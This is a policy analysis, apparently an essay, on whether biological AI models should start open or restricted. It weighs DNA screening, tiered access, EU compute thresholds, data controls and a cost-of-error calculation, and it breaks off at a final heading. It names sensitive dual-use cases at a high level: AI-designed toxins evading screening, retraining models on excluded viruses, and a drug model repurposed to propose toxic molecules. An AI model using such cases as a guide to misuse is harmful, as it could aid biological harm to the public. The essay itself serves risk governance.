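A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with known hazards and check who the customer is. Defenders of open release consider this a better place to intervene than the model. Screening covers designs from every model, including those already on thousands of hard drives, as well as dangerous orders that involve no AI. Participants at the 2025 roundtable also thought that safeguards outside the models were the most practical. Halstead recommends that governments make screening mandatory.

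They have mostly not done so. American officials issued guidance in 2023 and a framework in 2024 that relied on conditions on federal research grants, and the Trump administration was revising the framework when Rivera wrote. He found that few governments had any means of enforcement, and that no American agency had the authority to audit DNA suppliers independently. Private tests suggested that some suppliers screened badly or not at all. In August 2026 Pappas still said that many suppliers screen voluntarily.

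Screening also has a technical weakness, because most systems look for similarity to known hazards and AI can produce sequences that resemble none of them. Researchers at Microsoft found in 2025 that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could evade screening. Rivera reports that several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of such sequences before their developers updated them. The fix was quick, which is encouraging, but it happened only because somebody looked for the flaw. The test also involved proteins, which are simpler than whole viruses. Rivera wants screeners to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and says this will take substantial new research.

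Governments can add other checks after the design stage. Wain-Hobson writes that a recent American policy on high-risk research prohibits scientists from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens, though his essay gives no details of how officials will enforce it.

The screening argument supports leaving models open by default only in a country that requires screening, because otherwise someone with a dangerous design can order from a supplier that doesn't check. Rivera himself treats screening as one late safeguard among several, and recommends others during a model's development and before its release.

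### What "safe" would mean

Rivera argues that officials need threat models to restrict biological models sensibly. A threat model describes who might cause harm, with which tool and by what steps. Without one, a developer cannot tell which models need controls, who should run those controls, or which applicants to trust. The usual performance measures don't help. One common statistic measures how well a model's ranking of candidate molecules matches laboratory results, but it is little guide to whether anyone could use the model to hurt people. So if models started out restricted, the university group with the genome model would not know what to submit.

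"Dangerous" is no better defined than "safe". Under a permissive start, the regulator would have to prove danger without a clear standard and would fail, just as someone trying to prove a model safe would under a restrictive one. Either way, every model would stay in the tier where it began. The vagueness of threat models therefore makes the starting tier matter a great deal, but it is no reason to prefer one start over the other. Rivera's conclusion also depends on his judgment that controls imposed in ignorance would do more harm than good.

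Threat models have also become less vague since he wrote. In February 2026 RAND published a tool for scoring AI-assisted biological designs. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, it covers five functions of viruses, such as which hosts they infect, and rates how severe a change would be and how much skill it would take. The National Academies committee had already named abilities to watch for, including accurate prediction of how easily a virus spreads. Rivera cites this list and says it needs more rigorous analysis. He also doubts that one set of tests could cover all models, because their inputs and outputs differ so much.

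### Checking models in the open

Rivera's remaining argument is that scientists find mistakes by running each other's models. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it let Google DeepMind leave out the code. A group of researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not had access to the code. Outsiders could use a hosted version, but only ten times a day and with a fixed set of small molecules, so they couldn't test the company's claims properly. The researchers also predicted that other groups would waste time rebuilding the model. This had happened with AlphaFold 2, which researchers rebuilt as an open model called OpenFold.

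Openness also lets people undo a developer's precautions. The Evo team left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the first version's training data. Shortly after the release, other researchers trained the model further on those viruses. Rivera himself reports this and accepts that filtering the training data, a common safeguard, works only if the developer also controls access to the weights.

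Open release has also produced far more checks of whether models are accurate than of whether they are dangerous. Developers have reported scores for 72 models on ProteinGym, a public set of tests that includes predicting how mutations affect proteins. Scientists compete to do well on tests like these, and open release makes the results easy to verify. Open release may make it possible to examine how people could misuse the same models, but scientists have little reason to do so.

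### Nobody has to look

The main difficulty with the permissive case is that developers have no incentive to test their models. A model moves to a stricter tier when somebody shows that it is dangerous, but no one has a duty to find out. A developer that tests its own model for misuse risks restrictions and gains nothing if the result is good. Outsiders would have to pay for the tests themselves. The open tier would therefore not distinguish harmless models from unexamined ones. Berke thinks that American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act; by then the weights would be public.

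The National Academies committee proposed an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which new datasets or models should prompt a closer look. If researchers assembled viral genomes linked to good data on how outbreaks spread, for example, officials would check for new models of transmissibility. The strategy doesn't depend on developers testing their own models, and it gives some warning, because the data have to exist before a model can learn from them.

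The phage study shows how hard it is to write such a rule. The committee says a model should be assessed for weapons risk if, for example, it "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself. Readers could disagree about whether 16 successes in 285 attempts counts as predictable, since the committee gave no success rate. It also did not say whether a virus that infects bacteria should count.

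Halstead proposes that governments regularly review the published literature. Officials would list dangerous capabilities, estimate how much risk each would create, and then read academic and industry papers to see which released models appear to have them. The findings could lead to closer tests, voluntary guidance or new rules, and perhaps eventually to a requirement for government approval before anyone publishes an especially risky tool.

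Halstead prefers literature reviews to red-teaming because testers of a biological model might have to generate a new dangerous design and make it in a laboratory to see whether it works. Testers of a chatbot, by contrast, usually check whether it gives novices information that experts already have. A literature review creates no new hazards and costs little, though Halstead would still keep the results confidential.

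The Global Risk Index is close to what he describes, and ACHS (2026), a health-security centre in Asia, presents a similar six-step method that others can repeat. So the reviews are feasible. They would also miss a good deal:

- Halstead's reviews would cover models already released, so they could affect the next version of a dangerous model but not the copies people already have.
- Papers contain the tests that their authors ran. The five-person genome group ran only standard prediction tasks, and a reviewer would find nothing alarming in its paper even if the model could do something alarming.
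- Companies keep some models in-house, and careful scientists leave worrying results out of print. Halstead himself expects much of the work on these risks to stay unpublished or heavily redacted.
- A review of the original Evo paper would have found a model with limited ability on viruses of complex organisms, when a version with further training on them appeared soon afterwards.

A clean review is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Halstead calls the reviews a first step, and they would at least make someone responsible for checking.

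Rivera would go further and have some models checked before release. He suggests the Commerce Department could require companies to report models with potentially worrying capabilities and submit them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing. For federally funded research, the White House science office could require one review before a grant is awarded and another before the model is released. Both ideas depend on officials recognising a potentially dangerous model before anyone has tested it and, for grant applications, before it exists.

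## Starting tiers that depend on visible features of the model

Rivera's pre-release checks need a way to identify worrying models before they are tested. A conditional start does this with visible warning signs. If the signs are reliable, only a handful of developers bear the burden of the checks, and the rest publish as they do now.

Any visible feature used to assign starting tiers will misplace some models, and developers will learn to avoid the features that lead to restriction. A developer who does this by leaving out dangerous data makes the model safer, but one who does it by skipping a laboratory test has the same model and knows less about it.

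### What a developer could look up

Training on pathogen data is the warning sign with the most evidence behind it. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats these results as early evidence that a model needs data on human pathogens to design more dangerous ones.

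Other people can put the missing data back, as they did with the first Evo. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect people, after which it had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The adapted model would itself have the warning sign, but that only helps if whoever made it publishes it. A developer can also fail to mention the data, and since most developers do not publish their training data, a regulator would often have to rely on what they declared.

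Carter and Butchello count new experimental data as a risk factor because data are the bottleneck for pathogen-related models, and new measurements may give a model abilities that no other has. Access controls also work better on such a model, because nobody can rebuild it from public data. But a lot of harmless work produces new data. A developer could avoid the risk factor by publishing the measurements a few months before the model. The model would then be based on public data, and everyone else would have the data too, which is worse than having no rule.

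Laboratory validation is the visible feature most likely to backfire as a basis for starting tiers. A model whose designs have been shown to work is more useful to a malicious person than an untested one, which is presumably why Carter and Butchello put an unvalidated genome model as low as level 2. But a successful test does not change the model. Both Evo models were already public when King and colleagues built working phages from their designs, so the validation came months too late to act on. A rule that penalises validation also rewards developers for not testing, or for leaving the tests to a collaborator who publishes later.

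Breadth across organisms points to the models that other people are most likely to adapt, but it misses specialised ones. The example at level 3 of the NTI scheme covers a single virus used in gene therapy. A developer could also split a broad model into several narrow ones without losing much. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that the output of one narrow biological model often makes a good input for another.

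Researchers whose model falls near a tier boundary also have a career incentive to get it placed on the open side. An academic at the University of Virginia who sits on promotion committees writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to get such committees to value open-source software, and that most still would not treat a model released under managed access as a comparable contribution.

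### Computing power

Lawmakers have mostly used a different feature, the amount of computation that went into training. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and for chatbots it has been a rough guide to ability.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the classification stands if the Commission disagrees. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks. It chooses how, though restricting access would be a typical way.

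Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, found that these duties probably do not reach ESM3, because a model must count as general-purpose before the Commission can classify it as a systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines give two indicative conditions for counting as general-purpose. The model must have been trained with more than 10²³ operations, and it must be able to generate language, or else images or video from text. ESM3 takes in and produces descriptions of proteins. The Commission insists on language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models outside the law include those that play chess or simulate the weather.

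The Act leaves more room than the guidelines do to count biological models as general. One explanatory passage treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The annex on systemic risk lists biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs. Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, sees two ways for the EU to include biological models without new legislation. It could count protein sequences as a language, or rely on a clause in the guidelines that admits other models which, exceptionally, perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

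Qureshi and colleagues are more doubtful about the first route, since the guidelines refer to speech and seem to mean human language. They think the quickest remedy is for the Commission to designate ESM3 by its own decision, and they also want it to revise the guidelines. Amending the Act so that a model could be classed as posing a systemic risk without being general-purpose would be more robust but much slower. Hopkins objects to relying on decisions about single models, because any model that nobody brought to the regulator's attention would stay unregulated, which is in effect a permissive starting tier.

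The evidence also supports covering ESM3 less strongly than the wording does. Qureshi and colleagues judged that the model could plausibly make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they worked from its documentation, took no measurements, and describe the ratings as subjective.

Both analyses put ESM3's training at about 10²⁴ operations, but they attribute the figure to different versions of the model. Qureshi and colleagues attribute it to the smallest, which anyone can download for academic use, and Hopkins attributes it to the largest, which EvolutionaryScale offers only through an API. The figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data, that the model reads. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues cite, one pass through the data comes to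 roughly 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest version (1.4 billion parameters) and 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest (98 billion). The smallest would need some 165 passes to reach the reported total, and the largest between two and three.

If so, the downloadable ESM3 probably falls below even the 10²³ threshold. Dropping the language condition would then cover the version already offered through an interface with safety filters, but not the downloadable one, which worried Qureshi and colleagues because a malicious person could run it at home. Many university models would be exempt anyway, because the Act excludes those developed solely for scientific research.

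The United States once had a computing threshold specific to biological models. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report to the federal government and share safety test results when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was primarily biological sequences. Only about three biological models exceeded the lower threshold. The order did not restrict access to models, and a developer could have avoided the lower threshold by adding enough other data that sequences no longer made up most of the total. Manlangit and colleagues found no replacement with the same attention to biosecurity.

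A lower threshold would not help much. The day-long runs at the small end of Epoch AI's database used something like 10²⁰ operations, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover most of the harmless models in the field. NTI's level 3 example, the gene-therapy model, is trained on the genomes of one small virus and would need little computation, whereas a huge model that predicts protein shapes may need no controls. Compute is hard to hide and easy to check, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a biological model is.

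### Sorting the data instead of the model

Bloomfield and colleagues would place the controls a step earlier, on the data that make a model dangerous. A version of their proposal, published in *Science* in February 2026, sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect complex organisms. The next levels cover data on traits such as the ability to cross from animals to people. Level 4 covers measurements on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones.

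The controls would apply only to a narrow class of newly created data, so existing public collections would stay public. Governments would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing helps most then. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

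For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments. A researcher sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records. Developers could train models inside such an environment but could not take out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Such a model would start on a controlled server, so the data level would determine its starting tier without a separate classification. Restricting the data would also make open release of other models less worrying, because outsiders who wanted to adapt one would struggle to get the data.

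This would be harder to evade than a rule about finished models, because a developer cannot secretly train on data it has never received. However, the existing environments have handled statistical research, and large training runs may need purpose-built computing clusters that do not yet exist.

The bigger doubt is about the science behind the scheme, which assumes that a model needs measurements of what a virus does and learns much less from sequences alone. King and colleagues' phage models used sequences without such measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this work and accept that they would have to revise the levels if large collections of sequences turn out to be enough. In that case the scheme would offer little protection, because most sequences are already public. One of Bloomfield's colleagues on the paper is Berke, the RAND engineer who said nobody knows how much virus-specific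 data a model needs.

### Three invented models

The features are easier to judge when they meet particular cases. Suppose three university groups each finish a model in the same week.

The first group designs enzymes for laundry detergent that survive hot water. It trained its model on public protein data and on 40,000 variants that it made and measured, and several designs work in the laboratory. The second group predicts which mutations would let influenza escape the antibodies people have, so that vaccine makers can plan ahead. It used viral sequences and new laboratory measurements, and it tested its predictions. The third group proposes new drug molecules and predicts which would be toxic to patients, so that chemists can discard them early. It used public data on known chemicals and did no laboratory work.

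| Feature | Detergent enzymes | Influenza mutations | Drug toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen data in training | No | Yes | No |
| New experimental data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wide range of organisms | No | No | No |
| Laboratory validation | Yes | Yes | No |
| More than 10²³ operations | No | No | No |
| Tier if any one sign restricts | Restricted | Restricted | Open |
| Tier if only pathogen data restrict | Open | Restricted | Open |

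The influenza model starts in the right place under either rule, and its developer could hardly avoid the sign without giving up the model's purpose. The detergent model's starting tier depends on how a scheme combines the signs. If any one sign is enough, the group must check the identity of everyone who uses a model meant to help wash clothes at a lower temperature. A sensible scheme would count new data and validation only for models that already have some connection with pathogens or toxins. Carter and Butchello do this in part by referring to new "pathogen-related" data.

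Both rules misplace the drug model. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a model built for drug discovery, changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within hours had it propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules, some of them known agents. Nothing in the table shows that this is possible. The mistake is less serious than overlooking a pandemic virus, since someone would still have to make a molecule and the National Academies committee expected harm from toxins to be local. Even so, the drug model starts fully open, while the detergent model may not.

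A scheme could add a feature for models that predict toxicity, but another omission would then turn up. Or it could ask developers to read the misuse scenarios in the NTI scheme, which include altering known toxins, and decide whether any fits their model. The drug group would probably see that one does. But developers would then be making a judgment about misuse instead of looking something up. Other groups would judge differently, and the rule would lose some of the ease and consistency that made it attractive.

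Starting tiers that depend on a model's features also need a rule for developers who don't know whether their model has a given feature. A group that trained on a large public collection may be unable to say whether it contains human viruses, because the labels are incomplete. Counting "don't know" as "no" rewards developers who never look, while counting it as "yes" puts everyone with untidy records in a restrictive starting tier. Counting it as "yes" seems better for this question, since checking a list of sequences usually takes hours, not months.

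### American policy in late 2026

No US federal law sets a starting tier for biological models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for legislators updated on 16 November, still says that Congress may continue to assess the effects of AI on biology.

The closest thing to a federal rule is a research funding policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, which appears to be the one Wain-Hobson mentioned. It forbids federal money for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society, and it requires an independent review of experiments that might do so. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, so scientists may build models and use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person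 on the government's lists of concern. The policy begins to apply when a research proposal includes plans to make such an agent.

American officials therefore do sort research by a visible feature, whether anyone intends to take a design into the laboratory. A model that stays on a computer starts under permissive rules, whatever its training data. This makes sense for funded scientists, who must describe their plans in a grant application. But the rule does nothing about a stranger who downloads the model, and institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow it. Some of this may change, as the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI and biology, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance.

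Other proposals would bring the United States closer to a starting tier that depends on a model's visible features. In December 2025, Jassi Pannu, a health security researcher at Johns Hopkins who helped write the data levels, asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation define "the narrow subset of biological AI models that pose societal risks" (Pannu, 2025). An agency can revise such a definition faster than a legislature can amend a number in a statute, but the next administration could also abandon it more easily.

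Congress has given more attention to other parts of the problem. The main biosecurity bill of 2026 would make DNA suppliers screen their orders and verify their customers, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*. In September, OpenAI endorsed several bills, including a Web of Biological Data Act and a provision for independent evaluators inside leading AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Since Pappas described screening as largely voluntary, officials have imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* report included in Homeland Security Newswire's November roundup, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Stronger screening helps Rivera's side of the argument, but it doesn't settle which models, if any, should start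 under controls.

### Restrictions that lapse

A scheme could attach a time limit to the starting tier. For example, the government could restrict a flagged model for 180 days, and the restriction would lapse if nobody assessed the model in that time. No published scheme for biological models appears to include such a limit, but it would keep a harmless model from staying restricted indefinitely. It would also shift the burden of delay to the regulator, which would have to act in time to keep the restriction.

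The regulator would need enough assessors to keep up. Epoch AI's database grew by more than 500 models a year. If one in ten were flagged for their features, assessors would face over 50 models a year. The Global Risk Index covered about that many in total, without any laboratory tests. If the regulator fell behind, the scheme would amount to a permissive start with a six-month wait, and developers would soon learn that the easiest course was to hand over nothing and wait out the six months.

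The time limit would work better if it started only once the developer had supplied its training data, test results and a description of who might misuse the model. The restriction could also lapse by one step instead of completely, so that a model leaving level 3 moved to level 2, which has lighter checks. A complete lapse on day 181 would come too soon if an assessor found a serious problem on day 200.

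Under existing rules, restrictions mostly do not expire automatically. The American policy of July 2026 asks reviewers to report within 90 days where practicable, but an experiment that needs their review cannot go ahead simply because the 90 days have passed. Under the EU Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then give new reasons. Both arrangements suit a small number of serious cases with a staffed office to handle them, but would suit a university group's unexamined model much less well.

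### Models that are already public

Any new rule also has to deal with models that people have already downloaded. Exempting them seems sensible, since a restriction would burden the honest users who comply without removing existing copies. Bloomfield and colleagues make a similar argument about data. The EU instead gave providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two more years to meet their obligations.

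A blanket exemption for models that are already public would cover most of the tools that RAND rated Red, and any later versions of them. If the exemption applied to a model's name or family, a developer could add pathogen data to an exempt model, call the result version 2, and keep the exemption. The exemption should apply only to the exact weights that are already public, and later versions should be assessed with the same questions as new models.

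Suppose a group trains a genome model on the same public sequences as an older, exempt public model of the same size. Restricting the new model would protect nobody, because a malicious person would use the older one, and it would penalise the group for arriving late. A scheme could let a developer rebut the presumption by pointing to a public model with matching data and computation. This would be much easier than proving safety, but it would also let one careless release set the standard for every model after it, including some that turn out to be more capable for reasons not reflected in the visible features.

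For that reason, models exempt from restriction should still be assessed. The public models are the ones that somebody could misuse today, and each assessment would give later developers a known case to compare against. If an assessor found that a public model was dangerous, hosting sites could still stop distributing it, its developers could stop improving it, and DNA suppliers could be told what kinds of design to look for.

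## Which mistake costs more

Whichever starting rule a government chooses, it will leave some dangerous models open and restrict some harmless ones. The rules differ in how many mistakes of each kind they produce, so the choice depends on how bad each kind is. A short calculation can compare the two. Most of its inputs are guesses, but it shows which guesses affect the result.

### The threshold

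Let p be the chance that an unassessed model is high-risk, meaning it would seriously help someone who wanted to cause biological harm. Let L be the expected loss if a high-risk model is open, which is the chance that somebody misuses it multiplied by the resulting harm. Let D be the benefit people lose when a regulator restricts a harmless model.

Opening the model costs L if it is high-risk and nothing if it is harmless, so the expected cost is p × L. Restricting it costs D if it is harmless and nothing if it is high-risk, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Restriction is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × D, which works out to:

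p > D / (D + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that D is $1 million and L is $99 million. The threshold is then 1%. If p is 2%, opening the model costs $1.98 million on average and restricting it costs $0.98 million. If p is 0.5%, opening it costs $495,000 on average and restricting it costs $995,000. Only the ratio of L to D affects the threshold, so a D of $1,000 and an L of $99,000 would also give 1%.

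The calculation leaves out the good uses of high-risk models, such as the influenza model that helps vaccine makers plan ahead. Counting them barely changes the result. If restricting a high-risk model also cost $1 million in lost benefits, the threshold would be 1/99. The calculation also assumes that restriction prevents the whole of L, which is a more serious simplification because it is often untrue.

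### What waiting is worth

The calculation so far assumes the decision is final, but most proposals would restrict a model only until somebody assesses it. If an assessment is certain to come and takes six months, and the model would have been useful for five years, researchers could lose only a tenth of D. A mistaken restriction would then cost $100,000, and the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. If the assessment never comes, researchers lose all of D and the threshold returns to 1%. With an even chance of an assessment, the threshold is about 0.55%.

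The threshold falls because a regulator can reverse a mistaken restriction, but nobody can reverse a mistaken release. If the developer had offered the model only through an API, it could shut off access after a bad assessment, when perhaps only a tenth of L had built up. The loss from either mistake would then be a tenth as large, and the threshold would be 1% again.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it intact. Developers can build on a preserved area later, but they cannot restore one they have built on. If better information is coming, only someone who has waited can act on it. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even for a person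 who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher argued that a planner should subtract the value of the lost option from an irreversible project's benefits, and go ahead if the project is still good enough.

In the invented example, with p at 0.5%, opening the model at once has an expected cost of $495,000, compared with $99,500 for restricting it until it is assessed. The difference, $395,500, is the value of being able to decide later and the most that anyone should pay for the assessment. The assessor doesn't have to be very accurate, because missing half of all high-risk models would raise the threshold only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

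Option value is a reason to wait only if waiting produces information. Economists later pointed out that it can be a reason to start a project when people can learn about the project only by starting it. Rivera's point that scientists find mistakes by running each other's models is an argument of this kind. The argument is weaker for misuse than for accuracy, because open release has produced few tests for misuse, and a regulator could learn as much by giving the model to a few trusted testers.

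### How common high-risk models are

The Global Risk Index, which scored tools from published information, is the obvious source for an estimate of p. It rated 13 of 57 tools Red, or 23%. If all the unscored tools were harmless, the Red share of the more than 1,100 tools that RAND found would be about 1.2%. Both figures are above the example's 1% threshold, but neither is a true base rate.

The 57 scored tools came from the frontier of the field, so the 23% probably overstates the chance that the five-person genome group's model would be rated Red. The 1.2% is almost certainly too low because it assumes that none of the unscored tools would be rated Red. If the 310 shortlisted tools that nobody scored had the same share of Red ratings as the 57, the pool would contain about 84 Red tools, or 7.6%.

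The true share could also be below 1.2%, since deeper testing may clear some of the 13 models. More worryingly, RAND says several of them can predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, but those predictions could be too inaccurate to use.

Assessing models chosen at random would give a better estimate of the share that are high-risk. If assessors examined 300 models, five times as many as the index scored, and found none that were high-risk, they could be about 95% confident that the share was below 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would have to examine nearly every model in the field.

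Regulators may not need a single probability for the whole field, because visible features can separate the models that are more likely to be high-risk from those that are less likely. Suppose 1.2% of models are high-risk, and that 60% of the high-risk models and 5% of the harmless ones trained on pathogen data. The 60% and 5% are invented. A model trained on pathogen data would then have a 13% chance of being high-risk, and a model trained without it would have a 0.5% chance. With a 1% threshold, the regulator should restrict the first kind and leave the second open, as a conditional start would. With a 0.1% threshold, it should restrict both. The economic case for restricting every unassessed model therefore depends heavily on assessments taking place.

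### How much harm an open model could do

Researchers have estimated the harm that AI in general could do by making biological attacks easier. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups using viruses that could cause an epidemic. The estimate multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the means to try;
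- the share who could make a virus;
- the share whom nobody would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack would start an epidemic;
- the number of people who would die.

Righetti puts the present chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. If AI systems could coach many science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning, the chance would rise to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the value US emergency planners place on a life saved, the extra deaths amount to about $100 billion a year (range $10 billion to $1 trillion). If AI or other technology also helped discover new viruses, the total would be about $440 billion (range $44 billion to $4 trillion). These figures assume that nobody adds safeguards.

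Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the estimates. Their median for the first scenario was lower, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year, but well within Righetti's range. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have moved their answers closer to Righetti's. Even so, some of the reviewers' individual ranges did not overlap.

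Surveys of larger groups also show wide disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting, and tests suggest one had already done so by April 2025.

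A later survey by the same institute should then have found a higher figure, but the median was still 0.3%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists about an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys used different groups and definitions, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason to be cautious about what experts say they would believe if some test were passed.

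Parry and colleagues then told their participants that language models had not significantly helped novices in the laboratory trial that Marshall and colleagues summarise. The median estimate of the risk fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and 9 raised it. Those who had forecast the trial's result more accurately had started with a lower estimate, 0.18%. By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing general-purpose models can already guide motivated people in developing biological weapons. Chan and colleagues report a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks were all on a computer.

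These figures cover all AI systems together, so none of them is L for a single biological model. They also mostly concern chatbots that help unskilled people, whereas biological models may be most useful to skilled groups, which Righetti's estimate excludes. The closest match to what a biological model might add is the difference between Righetti's two scenarios, about $340 billion a year from the discovery of new viruses. If one open model were responsible for a thousandth of that, L would be $340 million for each year of use, and with D at $1 million the threshold would be 0.3%. If it were responsible for a hundred-thousandth, L would be $3.4 million and the threshold would be 23%. Righetti's estimate doesn't show which fraction is closer to the truth.

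L also depends on other safeguards. In one scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI enables half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median expert puts the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate falls to 0.4% if companies also prevent users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. A government with a working screening law could therefore reasonably leave more models open than a government without one.

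### What a mistaken restriction costs

The evidence on D is thinner. Halstead writes that biological AI tools are already contributing to vaccine development and cancer therapy, but does not put a value on this. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that before 2020, working out the shape of a single protein took months or years of laboratory work and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 per protein, a D of $1 million would cover the cost of working out five shapes. Thousands of researchers use AlphaFold, so the loss from restricting a model like it could be far larger.

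This comparison exaggerates the typical loss in two ways. First, most models are far less useful than AlphaFold, and most laboratories would never have paid for those experiments, so the price of the old method overstates what the prediction is worth to them. Second, people who pass the checks can still use a restricted model. D is the value of the work that the checks delay or prevent, plus the cost of running them. The evidence on lost research is patchy.

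Both D and the protection depend on how strict the restriction is. Suppose a registration form costs $20,000 in lost work and prevents 2% of an expected loss of $99 million, or $1.98 million. The threshold is $20,000 divided by $2 million (the cost plus the prevented loss), which is again 1%. A light check is a better bargain than a strict one only if it reduces protection by a smaller proportion than it reduces cost.

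### When an equivalent model is already open

Restricting a model prevents no harm if a malicious person can download an equally good one elsewhere. If open alternatives would let an attacker do 90% of the harm, restricting the new model prevents only $9.9 million of the $99 million, and the threshold rises to 9%. If they would allow 99% of it, the threshold rises to 50%.

Alternatives to a restricted model are common. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools in the index had at least one open-source component. The full pool came from 76 countries, and Zakaria traces the 57 tools to 24 of those countries. Halstead adds that leading tools are fairly cheap to develop and that strict rules might lead developers to move abroad. A government that acted alone in restricting its own researchers' models could therefore protect very little.

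But open substitutes also reduce D. If the detergent enzyme group's model is restricted and a similar one is open, other chemists will use the open one and lose little. When substitutes reduce D and L by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same and the decision matters less. The checks still take as much work, which is a reason to leave the model open. Restricting it could still be better if the older open model is good enough for researchers but an attacker needs the new one's extra accuracy.

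Suppose five groups are about to release equivalent models, and a malicious person needs only one. Restricting only one model would achieve nothing, so each group can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference. Restricting all five would prevent the whole $99 million loss if they are high-risk and cost $5 million if they are harmless, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they are high-risk exceeds 4.8%. A regulator should therefore judge equivalent models as a group, before any of them is released. Restriction does the most good when a model can do something that no open model can.

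### Which disagreements change the answer

All the thresholds below come from the same invented starting point, with one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Restrict if p is above |
|---|---|
| None (D is $1 million, L is $99 million, no assessment comes) | 1% |
| An assessment is certain, and a tenth of D is lost in the wait | 0.1% |
| An assessment has an even chance of coming | 0.55% |
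| L is ten times larger | 0.1% |
| D is ten times larger | 9% |
| Restriction prevents only a tenth of L | 9% |
| L is two hundred times smaller | 67% |

The last row reflects a real disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the harm from one open model is proportional to the general risk of an outbreak, two forecasters at the ends of that range could agree on everything else and still have thresholds of 67% and 1%. The first would leave nearly every model open, while the second would restrict any model with a 2% chance of being high-risk.

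Whether 1.2% or 7.6% of models are high-risk matters only when the threshold falls between those figures, so it makes no difference at a threshold of 1% or 9%. Whether an assessment will come matters much more, because it can decide where to place any model whose p is between 0.1% and 1%, and many unassessed models without warning signs may be in that range. A government can also change whether an assessment will come by paying for it, but can do little to settle how many people would attempt an attack.

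### Tiny chances of enormous harm

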